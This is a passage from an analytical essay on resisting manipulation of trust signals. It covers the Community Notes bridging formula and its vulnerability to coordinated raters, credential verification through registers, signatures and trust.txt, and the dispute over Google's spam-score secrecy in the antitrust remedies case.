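rating = μ + u + n + f × g

where μ is an overall average, u is how generous the rater is, n is how helpful the note is, and f and g are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The system estimates all of these from past ratings and shows a note to everyone if n is high enough. A note that only one side likes gets most of its support from the f × g term, which does not count towards n.

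Suppose 80 raters from one side and 20 from the other judge two notes, and all are equally generous. In this simple case, a note's helpfulness depends on the midpoint between the two sides' levels of support.

| | Support on the larger side | Support on the smaller side | Plain average | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note with broad support | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

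The midpoint ranks the broadly supported note above the partisan one, whereas a plain average would do the reverse. But the midpoint also gives each rater on the smaller side more influence. Ten impostors could vote like that side for a few weeks and then all rate the broadly supported note unhelpful. Its support on the smaller side would fall to 47% and its midpoint to 58%, while its plain average would fall only to 64%.

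In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that bad-faith raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. The system also withheld many helpful notes without any attack. Because the raters were simulated, these figures do not show how often manipulation succeeds on X.

Because notes concern individual posts, a new source does not start at a disadvantage. The system can correct a false post, but it does not show whether its author is an expert.

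### Registers, signatures and membership files

Some claims of expertise are easy to check against an independent record. The British Psychological Society had no member matching the invented psychologist "Rachel Vaughn", and a program with access to its membership list could have detected this quickly. But the page would have passed this check if the publisher had used the name of a real psychologist. To rule that out, the person on the register has to confirm their connection to the page, for example by approving it from an account issued by the professional body.

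Digital signatures can make such approval hard to forge. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key with everyone. Software computes a short fingerprint of the article and signs it with the private key. A reader's software recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one word of the article has changed. A certificate from an organisation that has checked the signer's identity connects the public key to a name.

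News publishers can confirm their memberships with a simpler tool called trust.txt, which JournalList.net launched in 2018. A publisher puts a text file on its site that lists the associations it belongs to, and each association publishes a file that lists its members. Any site can claim to belong to a press association, but the claim counts only if the association's file lists the site. About 3,000 publishers were taking part by 2024.

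| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name on a professional register | A person of that name is qualified | Whether that person has anything to do with the page |
| Approval from the registered person's account | Somebody with access to the account approved the page | Whether the expert wrote it or even read it |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | Whether the content is true |
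| Matching trust.txt files | An association recognises the publisher | Whether a particular article is accurate |

These checks make credentials harder to fake, but they don't measure accuracy, and a real doctor can be wrong. An imitator can no longer invent a doctor and has to steal an account or pay a real doctor to approve the articles. A doctor who approves dangerous advice risks a disciplinary hearing. The checks are only as reliable as the organisation behind them. A certificate from a company that approves every paying applicant would fail in the same way as the privacy seals that Benjamin Edelman studied.

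How much verification disadvantages honest newcomers depends on the topic. A newly qualified doctor is on the register from the first day and benefits greatly, because verification substitutes for years of reputation. A patient who writes well about living with an illness has no register to appear on, and a doctor from a country without a searchable register may look like a fraud. A ranking model would therefore have to treat missing verification as neutral, at least on topics where experience matters more than formal expertise.

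### Secrecy and Google's spam scores

A signal is also harder to fake if imitators cannot see how a search engine measures it. Google is defending this kind of secrecy in the US antitrust case over its search business. Judge Amit Mehta's final judgment of 5 December 2025 requires Google to give approved competitors data on the pages in its index. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), this data includes each page's address, when Google first saw and last crawled it, the type of device it suits, and its spam score.

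Google gave notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend parts of the judgment in the meantime (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). In a sworn statement supporting the request, Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity". She argued that if the scores leaked from a competitor, spammers could use them to get around Google's defences. Spammers already buy or hack legitimate websites and replace their content, and a list of scores would show them which sites Google considers low-risk.

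A leaked list would also let a spammer train a model to predict the score from a page's features and test drafts on that model. But the US Department of Justice argued in its remedies brief that Google could share index data without undue risk of reverse engineering.

Google's argument has limits, too. According to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026), the judgment requires Google to disclose the index only once, so the scores would go out of date as pages changed and Google revised its methods. Brown Brothers Media found valuable sites without such a list. In Raifer and colleagues' ranking contest, students learned to copy winning texts without knowing the ranking formula.

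Mehta ordered the disclosures to help rivals compete with Google, a reason that had little to do with spam. Google's exclusive contracts with browser and phone makers had brought it far more queries than its rivals received, and it used data from those queries to improve its index and results. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), sharing data would narrow the resulting gap. Google uses spam scores to help decide which pages to leave out of its index and how often to revisit the others, so a competitor could use them to avoid wasting effort on junk.

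This reasoning is weaker for spam scores than for clicks. Mehta conceded in a footnote that the evidence did not establish how much the spam score depends on user data. If it depends on that data very little, the score is more a result of Google's engineering than of the illegal contracts.

The plaintiffs had also asked for measures of popularity and quality, including authoritativeness. Search Engine Roundtable's list of data doesn't include these, so Google's trust scores appear to remain secret.

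The judgment also contains protections against leaks. Competitors must meet security standards, accept regular audits and show every year that they still intend to compete with Google. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that audits alone would come too late, because the damage might already have happened. A licence forbids competitors to sell or share the data without permission. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but each additional company that holds the scores is another possible target for hackers.

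The Justice Department and a group of states are also appealing because they consider the remedies too modest (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing because it was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is in line for access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). By 30 October, Mehta was worried about delays in the preparations (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

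Whatever the court decides about competitors, secrecy harms everyone else. If Google wrongly scores a new site as spam, its owner cannot see the score or prove the mistake. Researchers also cannot measure how often this happens, or whether it happens more to small sites than to famous ones. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2026) told the court that the remedies matter to the public as well as to competition, but the judgment gives data to competitors, not to site owners or researchers.

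Outsiders can scrutinize a ranking system without making its details public. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets up a committee of five experts who may inspect Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. The committee checks whether Google obeys the judgment, not whether it ranks sites fairly. A similar committee could test the spam score for errors without telling spammers how it works.

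### Retraining and audits

Imitators adapt to any of these defences, so engineers have to keep retraining the ranking model, using labels that imitators cannot easily influence. Specialists could provide such labels by checking a page's claims, and investigators could do so by checking with an employer or a register whether its author exists. Both methods are too expensive to use on the whole web, but an audit needs only a sample. If 5% of the authors in the top medical results were invented, about 460 random checks would be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

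The sample has to be random, because imitators can also influence which sites an auditor looks at. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran into this problem when they chose candidates for their seeds. They began with sites from which a visitor could reach many others by following links, but spam was heavily overrepresented at the top of the list because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links, onto their own sites. The researchers had to remove every site that was missing from the major directories before checking the rest by hand.

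An audit of top results can find impostors that the model has promoted, but it will miss honest sites that the model has ranked too low. To measure the harm to newcomers, auditors also need specialists to judge the content of a random sample of new and low-ranked pages. Otherwise, a company could see that its model was removing fake doctors and not notice that it was also removing real doctors who had just started to publish.

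A company can also keep one check out of its ranking. If it confirmed authors' qualifications only in audits, a publisher would not rank higher by defeating the check, so its results would stay informative for longer. However, the ranking would lack a useful signal, and some impostors whom the company could have demoted would stay near the top.
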